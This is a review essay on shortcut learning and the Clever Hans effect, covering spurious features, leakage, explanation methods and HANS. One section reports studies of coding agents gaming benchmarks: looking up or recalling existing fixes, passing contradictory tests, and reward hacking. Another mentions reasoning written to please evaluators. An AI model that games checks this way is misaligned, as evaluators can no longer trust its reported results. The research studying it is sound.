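In the cow and camel photographs, the core part is the visible shape, which can be a cow, a camel or unclear. When the shape is clear, the background adds no information about the animal. When it is unclear, grass raises the probability of a cow from 50% to 90%, so the training condition holds. If users then apply the model to a balanced set of photographs, grass in a foggy photograph no longer indicates either animal, so the deployment condition holds too. A model that follows rule B or M has learned a shortcut, and one that follows rule S has not.

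In the reversed set, an unclear animal on grass is a camel 90% of the time, so the background is still informative and the deployment condition fails. The background therefore isn't spurious, and a model that uses rule B hasn't learned a shortcut, although it is wrong on 90% of the photographs. The condition also fails if 80% of the animals stand on their usual background. For these photographs, it holds only if exactly half do.

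The stars and moons example raises a different problem. Shape always determines the label there, so position adds no information and the training condition fails. By this definition, the network that learned position did not learn a shortcut. The conditions describe what an ideal predictor could gain from a feature, but networks may use a feature because it is easier to learn, even if it adds no information.

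The definition works better in the setting for which Tanaka and colleagues designed it. They train models to predict which of two optimization algorithms, programs that search for the lowest value of a function, will do better on a given problem. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter. Stretching the values unevenly without changing their order doesn't affect how these algorithms behave, but it changes many of the numerical features that describe the problem. A model that used all the features explained 85% of the variance on the original test problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A model that used only the features unaffected by stretching explained 45% on both.

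The drop can't be due to harder problems, because the correct answers are the same before and after the change. With wildlife photographs from new locations, a drop could occur because the new photographs are harder. The model with all the features was still much better on the original problems, so someone who expects similar problems in the future might reasonably prefer it.

### Is the mixed rule a shortcut?

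The table applies each definition to the three rules.

| Definition of a shortcut | Rule B | Rule S (shape) | Rule M (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the i.i.d. test but fails the balanced test | Yes (90% to 50%) | No (90% on both) | Unclear (98% to 90%) |
| Passes the i.i.d. test but fails the reversed test | Yes (90% to 10%) | No (90% on both) | Unclear (98% to 82%) |
| Relies on a feature that is irrelevant to the task | Yes | No | Probably |
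| Has a positive shortcut bias for the background | Yes (1.00) | Yes (0.18) | Yes (0.20) |
| Relies on a feature that adds information in training but not in balanced deployment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relies on a feature that adds information in training but not in reversed deployment | No | No | No |

Under the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, it is unclear whether rule M is a shortcut, because "fail" could mean several things. If failing means dropping to chance, as the network did with the stars and moons, M passes both tests. If it means doing worse than the shape rule, M passes the balanced test and fails the reversed one. If any substantial loss counts, M fails both. The answer also depends on what the developers intended. If they wanted a classifier that guesses from the scenery in fog, as a person would, M is the intended solution even though it loses 16 points on the reversed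 test, which the intended solution isn't supposed to do in the four nested classes.

The third row has "probably" in it because Steinmann and colleagues write that a model with a shortcut relies on spurious features "instead of" relevant ones. That describes rule B. Rule M uses the relevant feature whenever it can, and the background only for the other 20% of the images.

### Verdicts that leak into the evidence

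Shortcut learning can also mean that a model uses text that gives away the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict whether a claim at the UK Employment Tribunal succeeds. Such predictions could help someone decide whether to bring a claim. But researchers rarely have access to documents from before a decision, so they usually train on judgments, which judges write once they know the outcome. A summary that says the "claimant failed to" establish something largely reveals the verdict. The usual name for this problem is leakage, but Watson and colleagues also call it shortcut learning, a "Clever Hans" effect and a matter of linguistic artefacts.

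Their data cover 33,158 claims. One of their best classifiers used 5,000 three-word phrases, and they had a language model flag the 200 that seemed to reveal the outcome. They then tested classification without those 200 phrases and with only those 200. The scores are Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes (win, loss and other).

| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
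|---|---|
| All of them, in training and testing | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All of them in training, but not the flagged ones in testing | 60.85 |
| Only the unflagged ones, in training and testing | 61.62 |

The flagged phrases alone are enough to score well above the 51 or so that legal experts got on the same summaries. Watson and colleagues conclude that such phrases inflate performance. But removing them from the test lowered the original classifier's score by only 1.4 points, and a classifier that never saw them did almost as well. So although the classifier could have gotten most of its score from the leaked phrases, it needed them for very little of it.

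There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, the language model's flags were unreliable. On a sample of 30 phrases, it agreed with a law professor on 53% and with a doctoral student on 67%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which anyone would know before the hearing. Second, the classifier may have replaced the flagged phrases with other leaks that the language model missed. If so, the score of 61.62 still overstates how well it could predict outcomes before a decision.

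The definition by Tanaka and colleagues fits this case very well. In a judgment, a phrase such as "claimant failed to" carries information about the outcome, but it wouldn't appear in a document written before the hearing, so it can't help predict the outcome there. The target is also clear, because everyone agrees that the tool is for use before the decision. But "shortcut" is less precise than "leakage" here, because "leakage" means that the cue came from the answer itself.

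### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

Geirhos and colleagues already included reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward without doing what its designers wanted. In one of their examples, an algorithm learned to pause a game of Tetris to avoid losing. They write that reward functions often contain unexpected shortcuts, so "shortcut" here refers to a loophole in the scoring. Unlike the cow photographs, where a model learns to associate a cue with the label, the Tetris example does not require a misleading cue, only a rule that rewards the player for not losing.

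Researchers now use "shortcut" in this sense for language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) define "agentic shortcutting" as an action that satisfies a benchmark's checks without independently completing the task as intended. They studied benchmarks in which an agent has to change a software project so that it passes a set of tests. Instead of working out the change, an agent can try to find an existing solution or reproduce one from its training data. A panel of three language models read the full log of each attempt to judge whether the agent had tried to do this. On a sample, the panel agreed with human judges 87.8% of the time.

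On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks, three open models with internet access tried the exploit in 60.7% to 90.1% of their runs. When Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction to solve the problem independently, the rate fell to between 9.8% and 14.2%. The model that had tried the exploit most often passed 89.6% of its runs before the instruction was added and 76.9% after. According to the judges, it had both passed and used a successful exploit in 72.1% of its original runs. So it could solve most of the tasks without the exploit, much as the legal classifier could manage without the leaked phrases.

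A second benchmark, DeepSWE, is closer to a test of transfer. The agents tried to find or recall solutions at similar rates there, from 55.5% to 89.1%, even though a successful exploit helped them pass in at most 7.7% of runs with internet access.

The instruction changed the agents' behavior without any retraining, so it would be misleading to say only that the model had learned a shortcut. Whether it takes one depends on what the user asks. The standard instructions neither permitted nor prohibited looking up a solution, and an employer might be pleased with a programmer who found a published fix. The behavior is a problem here because the benchmark is meant to measure independent problem-solving. Under this definition, then, whether a behavior counts as a shortcut depends mostly on what was intended.

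*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of the uncertainty about intention. It alters the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task description, and tells the agent to follow the description. An agent that does so fails the tests, so any pass implies what the paper calls a "specification-violating shortcut". GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those in a set of simpler programming problems. On another version of the simpler problems, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%.

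In the four nested classes, the intended solution and the shortcuts both pass the ordinary test, and only an o.o.d. test separates them. In *ImpossibleBench*, only shortcuts pass the ordinary test, so we can identify them without changing the distribution or making a claim about transfer.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classifies individual results. A pass is "legitimate" if the solution reflects the capability the task is supposed to measure, and "unearned" if it doesn't. Some unearned passes are also violations, in which the agent exploits a weakness of the benchmark or misrepresents its work. The paper labeled 3,810 passing runs and treated each as legitimate unless a language-model judge found evidence against it, so it may have missed some unearned passes. The label "unearned" doesn't show whether the model learned a cue, or whether it would do the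 same thing under other instructions.

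## Clever Hans: from a horse to the explanation of neural networks

Researchers use "artifact", and sometimes "shortcut", for a property of the data alone. "Clever Hans" is harder to use this way because the name comes from a performer, a horse that appeared to answer questions. Machine learning researchers usually apply it to a trained model that gets right answers by an unsuitable method. Psychologists, who used the name first, apply it mainly to badly run experiments.

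### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904 a retired mathematics teacher, Mr. von Osten, exhibited his horse Hans free of charge in a Berlin courtyard. According to *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot and nodded or shook his head for "yes" and "no". Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also seemed to read German, know the calendar and recognize musical notes. He answered some strangers even when his owner was away, which made a trick less likely. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals that September and found none.

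The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, and Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst alternated questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew, so that fatigue or stubbornness in the horse couldn't explain any difference in accuracy. For addition problems, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

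| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Point out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently couldn't read or add, but these results don't show how he got his answers. Pfungst next fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he definitely couldn't. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been misleading because nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered around the edge. Counting those as trials without sight would have suggested that he could answer about half the questions without seeing anybody.

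Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. People who asked Hans a question bent forward slightly to watch his foot, and he started tapping. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly without noticing, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When Pfungst lowered his own head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

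In the laboratory, Pfungst took the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while each of twenty-five people thought of a number. All but two made similar head movements, mostly of less than a millimeter. Pfungst reports that the questioner could even turn his back to Hans, because the signal came from the movement of the head. Some later accounts describe the signal incorrectly. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Hans relied on facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing the questioner's face.

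Von Osten had spent about four years teaching Hans with wooden pins and a counting frame, rewarding him with bread and carrots. Pfungst reconstructed how Hans could have learned the wrong cue. The pins, the balls and the spoken words kept changing, and the only constant was that von Osten straightened up when Hans reached the right number. Hans got his reward if he stopped at that moment, so he learned to watch for the movement. A classifier can similarly learn to rely on the background of an image, since training rewards any feature that correlates with the label.

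### What psychologists learned from Hans

*Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* describes the concern raised by Hans. Experimenters usually know the correct answer, so an animal might respond to their unintentional cues instead of solving the problem. Since the cues come from the person running the test, the remedy is to change the test.

Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, gives the rule that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. His first job as a graduate student was to reward chimpanzees that were matching numerals to dots on a computer screen, and he was told never to look at the screen while they worked, so that he couldn't cue them. He also cites a study by Lit and colleagues in which handlers of drug and explosives dogs reported more alerts in places where they wrongly believed there was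 a scent. The dogs may have reacted to their handlers, or the handlers may have misjudged the dogs, but a handler who didn't know where to expect the scent would have prevented either error.

Beran considers any study without such controls flawed because the animal could have used a cue, even if there is no evidence that it did. A Clever Hans objection in this field can therefore be correct even if the animal solved the problem without one.

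Watching the experimenters is a weaker safeguard. In *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance*, a later study of learning in horses, an experienced trainer observed the other experimenters' posture and gaze during tests of the first 6 of 16 horses. This may have reduced cueing, but the circus manager had also watched von Osten and missed his head movements.

### The classifier that recognized a copyright tag

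In machine learning, the Clever Hans accusation is usually that a particular model does use a cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. Both recognized horses with excellent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. To find out how, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed attribution heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the output.

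Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's score for "horse" and divides it up backward, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its share on to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the model's output.

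The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag naming their source. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the classifier much as Pfungst had tested Hans. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits, more than the heatmap, are strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

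Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so the team also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which treats them as a network linked by similarity and looks for groups with few links between them. Large gaps between the eigenvalues computed in this step indicate well-separated groups, which a person then examines. For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps, each highlighting a different feature: a horse and rider, a tag in portrait format, a tag in landscape format, or hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding.

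SpRAy also exposed a problem in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so the preprocessing software padded the edges. In photographs of airplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Preprocessing introduced this cue, so an audit of the original photographs would not have found it.

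A person has to decide which of the clustered strategies count as "Clever Hans" behavior. Neither a hurdle nor a tag is part of a horse, but Lapuschkin and colleagues apply the term only to the use of the tag, presumably because they consider hurdles a reasonable clue, as people do. Calling a strategy "Clever Hans" therefore means both claiming that the model relies on a feature and judging that feature illegitimate.

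They also claim that the Fisher vector classifier is unlikely to detect horses in real-world data, which is harder to accept. Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have recognized many of those in some other way. It probably resembles the mixed rule for cows and camels, which uses the background for only some images, whereas Hans had no other way to answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) overstates the tag's role by attributing the classifier's nearly perfect recognition of horses to it, although at most a fifth of the horse photographs had one.

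### Removing the behavior

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) used SpRAy to look for such behavior in ImageNet and other datasets, then tried to correct the models. One method makes the cue useless in further training, for instance by adding it to images of other classes. Another keeps the trained weights unchanged and inserts layers that suppress the pattern corresponding to the cue.

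Others change the data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) generates images that contradict the unwanted strategy, the equivalent of camels on grass. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) prunes the dataset and argues that this permanently stops shortcuts from returning in newly trained models. That can be true only for the cues that the pruning removes. The paper defines the Clever Hans effect as reliance on "uninformative artifacts" that reduce a model's training error. This is inconsistent, because an artifact with no information about the label couldn't reduce the error, so "uninformative" must refer to the task as people understand it. Delzer and Bender have compared several correction methods.

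All these cases involve labels, but *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) extended the term to models that learn without them. Such a model may learn to represent images in a way that emphasizes an irrelevant detail, and every classifier built on it can then inherit the problem. The paper reports these effects in medical and industrial images and traces them mainly to the models' inductive biases. An association between a cue and a label can't explain what the models originally learned, because they had no labels.

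### Can an explanation reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

The tag in the horse photographs was easy to recognize once a heatmap pointed to it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations work as well when the user doesn't know what to look for. They needed models that were certain to rely on a cue, so they planted cues in one class of the training images. For example, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other cues were stripes and a blurred background.

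They measured reliance with a "spurious score". Take images without the cue that the model does not assign to the cue's class, add the cue, and count how many switch to that class:

Score = *P*[ *f*(*x* with cue) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ]

Here *f* is the model's answer and *j* is the class with the planted cue. A "spurious" model had to score above 0.85 on one of the cues, and a "normal" model below 0.1 on all of them.

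In the cow and camel photographs, let the cue be grass and the class "cow". Rule B classifies all 500 animals on sand as camels and changes every answer when grass replaces the sand, so it scores 1. Rule S scores 0 if its random guesses stay fixed. Rule M classifies 460 of the animals on sand as camels and changes its answer on the 100 unclear ones, so it scores about 0.22, which makes it neither spurious nor normal by these thresholds. The study therefore compares two extremes, and a model that uses a cue only sometimes might be harder to diagnose.

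Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation: heatmaps, computed by four methods; TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a prediction; and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They compared heatmaps using a similarity index that gives identical images a score of 1. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, and scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity.

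For the hand X-rays with the hospital tag, the spurious model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, so they highlighted a visible cue when it was in the image. But the normal model, which didn't use the tag, produced heatmaps that scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model relies on the tag. All the methods struggled with the blurred background.

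The remaining measure compared the two models' heatmaps on X-rays without the tag, to imitate a user who never sees the cue. Their similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal unknown cues. The three low scores don't directly support this, since they mean that the heatmaps did differ. But a user normally has only one model and so can't make this comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Other methods have similar limits. TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody thought to define, and influence functions help only if the user chooses an image with the cue.

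They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
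|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject it, although each lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. The heatmaps and TCAV made participants somewhat more cautious about the spurious model than about the normal one, while influence functions made them equally lukewarm about both.

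Adebayo and colleagues did not test SpRAy, so these results don't refute it. SpRAy looks for patterns across the whole collection, so it could find a cue that the user doesn't know about but the images contain, such as the tag in PASCAL VOC. But it would miss a cue that none of the available images contain. A person would also have trouble interpreting a cluster of heatmaps that highlighted the background if the cue was the background's blur and not its content.

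*Feature salience* (2026) later challenged heatmaps with experiments on watermarks and lightness. According to its full title, the salience of features, not their informativeness for the task, drives explanations. If that is right, a heatmap may highlight a watermark just because it stands out. This strengthens the case for checking every suspected cue by editing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

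### Diagnoses from silence

Some researchers use the horse's name without examining how a model makes its decisions. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier, trained classifiers on only the silent parts of recordings from the Pitt corpus, a collection of interviews. The classifiers were almost 100% accurate. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma tried this on other clinical datasets. The table gives their results with features from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for speech. The scores are weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size.

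| Dataset | Condition | Speakers | Full recording | Non-speech parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The evidence is weaker than the abstract's statement that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" the full audio in all the datasets. With these features, silence did so for two of the four conditions. In TORGO, a test set with a fifth of the speakers contains only three people. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants are not depressed, so a model that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Silence and the full recordings both gave scores of 0.74, which is not far above that. A fifth dataset, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted where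 each recording was made. Silence alone gave a score of 0.89, which is good evidence that background sound can identify a clinic.

Like the hypothesis-only test in language inference, this method shows that one part of the input carries information about the label, but not whether a model trained on the full input relies on it. Here "Clever Hans" refers to a pattern in the data that a model could exploit, which Gururangan and colleagues would have called an artifact. Jouaiti and Ma accordingly write that dataset-specific confounds "may" influence performance.

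### A dataset has no questioner

Pfungst's first control was to ask questions that nobody present could answer. This control has no direct equivalent for a fixed set of photographs, because the tag stays in the corner whatever the tester knows. The closest alternative is to remove the tag, as the blinders removed the horse's cue.

The cues also differ in how widely they work. Hans could answer a question on any subject, as long as he could see someone who knew the answer or thought they did. The cue revealed the answer the questioner expected, even if it was wrong, as when he tapped 14 for 3 plus 4. The copyright tag helps a model recognize only horses, and only in pictures from the same photographers or websites. Among datasets, SNLI is closest to Hans's case, because its workers knew the label when they wrote each hypothesis and unintentionally gave it away. But they wrote the sentences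 before any model saw them, so no model could influence what they wrote.

Researchers often use the name to question whether a language model has an ability. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira et al., 2023) tested whether models can reason about what other people believe. In a typical story, a character reads a false label on a closed bag, and the model has to say what the character thinks is inside. If the bag is transparent, the usual answer is wrong because the character can see the contents. The models did well on some tasks but struggled with altered versions, and the researchers concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics. HANS, a test set for language inference whose name alludes to the horse, uses a similar strategy. Lower accuracy on new examples suggests a heuristic but doesn't identify the cue. Shapira and colleagues tested models from 2023, so their scores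 are weak evidence about current models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses Clever Hans to raise an even more general doubt about systems that describe a model's internal states in words. These systems count a description as successful if another component can reconstruct the state from it. The paper argues that successful reconstruction, like a correct answer from Hans, confirms the output but not how the system arrived at it. It doesn't claim that the system uses any particular cue.

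*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) applies the comparison to models trained to write out their reasoning. If evaluators reward reasoning that looks careful, a model may learn to write that way without making its actual computation more visible. The evaluators' approval corresponds to the carrots von Osten gave Hans, but nothing in this example corresponds to the head movement that Hans took as his cue to stop.

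*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes a situation much closer to the original Clever Hans case. A person who knows the solution to a problem keeps prompting a model until it gives the right answer. The model may only be guessing while the person steers it, perhaps unintentionally, by objecting to wrong answers and accepting the right one. Pfungst's first control would work here almost unchanged, with someone who doesn't know the solution writing the prompts.

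## Claims about a feature and claims about a rule

Pfungst found that the horse Hans was watching people's heads. A head movement has no bearing on the sum of 3 and 4, so it should not affect the answer at all. This is a feature-level claim. Many critics of models instead make a rule-level claim, that the cue should affect the answer but the model uses it wrongly, for example by ignoring everything else or giving the cue too much weight.

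The two claims need different tests. If a cue shouldn't affect the answer, a tester can change only the cue and check that the model's answer stays the same. If the cue should affect the answer, that test doesn't work, because changing the cue may also change the correct answer. The tester has to keep the cue, change the rest of the input and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. Hiding the cue from the model makes sense as a fix in the first case, but in the second the model needs examples where the cue appears with a different correct answer.

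The usual terms make it easy to confuse the two kinds of claim. Eisenstein describes the common intuition that spurious correlations are "features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general". This describes the feature as unreliable, even though the problem may be a rule that uses it. The 2020 definition of "shortcut" is about decision rules, but the same paper also refers to shortcut features.

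### The word "not"

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares two cues that language researchers call spurious. One is the name of a director in a film review. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is favorable whoever made the film, so a model should ignore the name. The other is negation in natural language inference. The premise that a sum of money compounds over time implies that it will grow and contradicts the hypothesis that it will not grow. A model that ignored "not" could not tell these two hypotheses apart.

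A model should avoid the rule that "not" means contradiction. The premise "The shop is closed" entails the hypothesis "The shop is not open", for example. The rule helps a model on SNLI because negation is so common among the dataset's contradictions. Calling "not" itself an artifact blames the word instead of that frequency, and might lead somebody to delete the word.

Even a careful definition can be read as a claim about a feature or a claim about a rule. Gardner and colleagues assume that no single feature should carry information about the label. Joshi and colleagues take this to mean that a model should not rely on a single feature at all, and object that the correct label depends on "not", so the model's answer should too. But the premise could also be read as a warning against answering from one word alone, which is a claim about a rule and is compatible with Joshi and colleagues'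 view.

### Word overlap and HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a cue that depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. A model that only checks whether the hypothesis reuses the premise's words will get the first right and the second wrong. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models use three such heuristics, each a special case of the one before.

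- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails when "The doctor was paid by the actor" comes with "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but the doctor did the dancing.
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept", which may be false.

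Training on MultiNLI does little to steer a model away from these rules. Of the 392,702 training examples, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. A model that always followed the heuristic would therefore get less than 0.07% of the training set wrong because of it, and its score on an i.i.d. test would barely drop. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise is negated and the hypothesis isn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by adding a crude rule about negation while still using the overlap heuristic.

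McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for the heuristics. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in either order, so that a model couldn't use common sense to reject a hypothesis. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and chance accuracy is 50%.

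"Right for the Wrong Reasons" evaluates four models trained on MultiNLI. DA compares words without regard to order, ESIM reads them in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical parse, and BERT had already learned from a large amount of other text.

| Model | MultiNLI test | Entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
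| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT's average over the six classes is about 55%, close to chance, but guessing would have given about 50% in every class. Crowd workers got only 76% of HANS right, but their accuracy was nearly the same on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the heuristics probably didn't cause their errors. Their average covers only the 95 workers who passed some simple control questions, and excludes the 105 who failed. Three linguists averaged 97%.

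Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so the test can show whether overlap is enough to make a model answer "entailment", but not whether the model takes overlap into account. BERT did not always follow the rule that overlap means entailment. It was right on 39% of the non-entailment examples with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those where the subject and object were swapped.

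McCoy and colleagues tested training on exceptions by adding 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, to the training data. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on all six classes, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). DA still got only 26% of the non-entailment overlap examples right, as one would expect from a model that doesn't represent word order.

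A further experiment shows how a new bad rule can replace an old one. BERT was originally right every time a passive sentence was paired with the active version that follows from it. When McCoy and colleagues left these pairs out of the added examples but kept passives paired with active sentences that do not follow from them, BERT's accuracy on the omitted kind fell to 0%. It had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Overlap and the passive voice are both relevant to the answer, but in each case the network treated one cue as decisive.

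Later results depend on the model and the test. *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT in the ordinary way three times and found average accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailment classes. The best correction method that didn't lower accuracy on entailment raised these to 55%, 19% and 35%. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT, correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailment examples after training on MultiNLI. Researchers have also applied HANS to large language models, as in *Lost in Inference* (2024). But people normally use the largest current models without special training on MultiNLI, so BERT's scores are weak evidence about them.

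*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) takes a poor score on HANS as a sign that a model probably uses the heuristics. Joshi and colleagues tested models on examples from MultiNLI's own development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. On the non-entailment examples, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% and BERT 82.5%, compared with 56.2% and 12.9% on HANS. HANS requires understanding passives and words like "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so some failures may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the heuristics. But the MultiNLI subset may understate how much models use the heuristics, because nearly a fifth of a hypothesis's words can be new, and if one of them is "not", a model could get the right answer by the negation rule.

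### A cat with an elephant's skin

Texture is a harder case, because an elephant's skin is part of an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks chose it between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet) of the time.

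Geirhos and colleagues write that the networks may be taking a "shortcut" by focusing on local textures. Their experiment supports a claim about a rule, that texture outweighs shape when the two conflict. It doesn't show that texture should not count. It also doesn't show that "elephant" is the wrong answer, since they told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. They judge the networks by what people do, which is the human-likeness frame.

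They also tried making texture useless by repainting ImageNet in the styles of random paintings and training a network called ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Some of this loss must come from the unfamiliar look of real photographs. A network trained on both versions, then again on the ordinary one, could learn from texture as well as shape. It scored 76.7%, slightly better than the original.

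Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar trade-off with milder changes to the training images, such as blur, noise and color distortion. These changes raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5% to 62.2%. Its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on hand-drawn sketches but fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a model may need texture to tell apart dog breeds with similar shapes. Whether the shift toward shape is an improvement therefore depends on whether the user needs to classify sketches or photographs of dogs.

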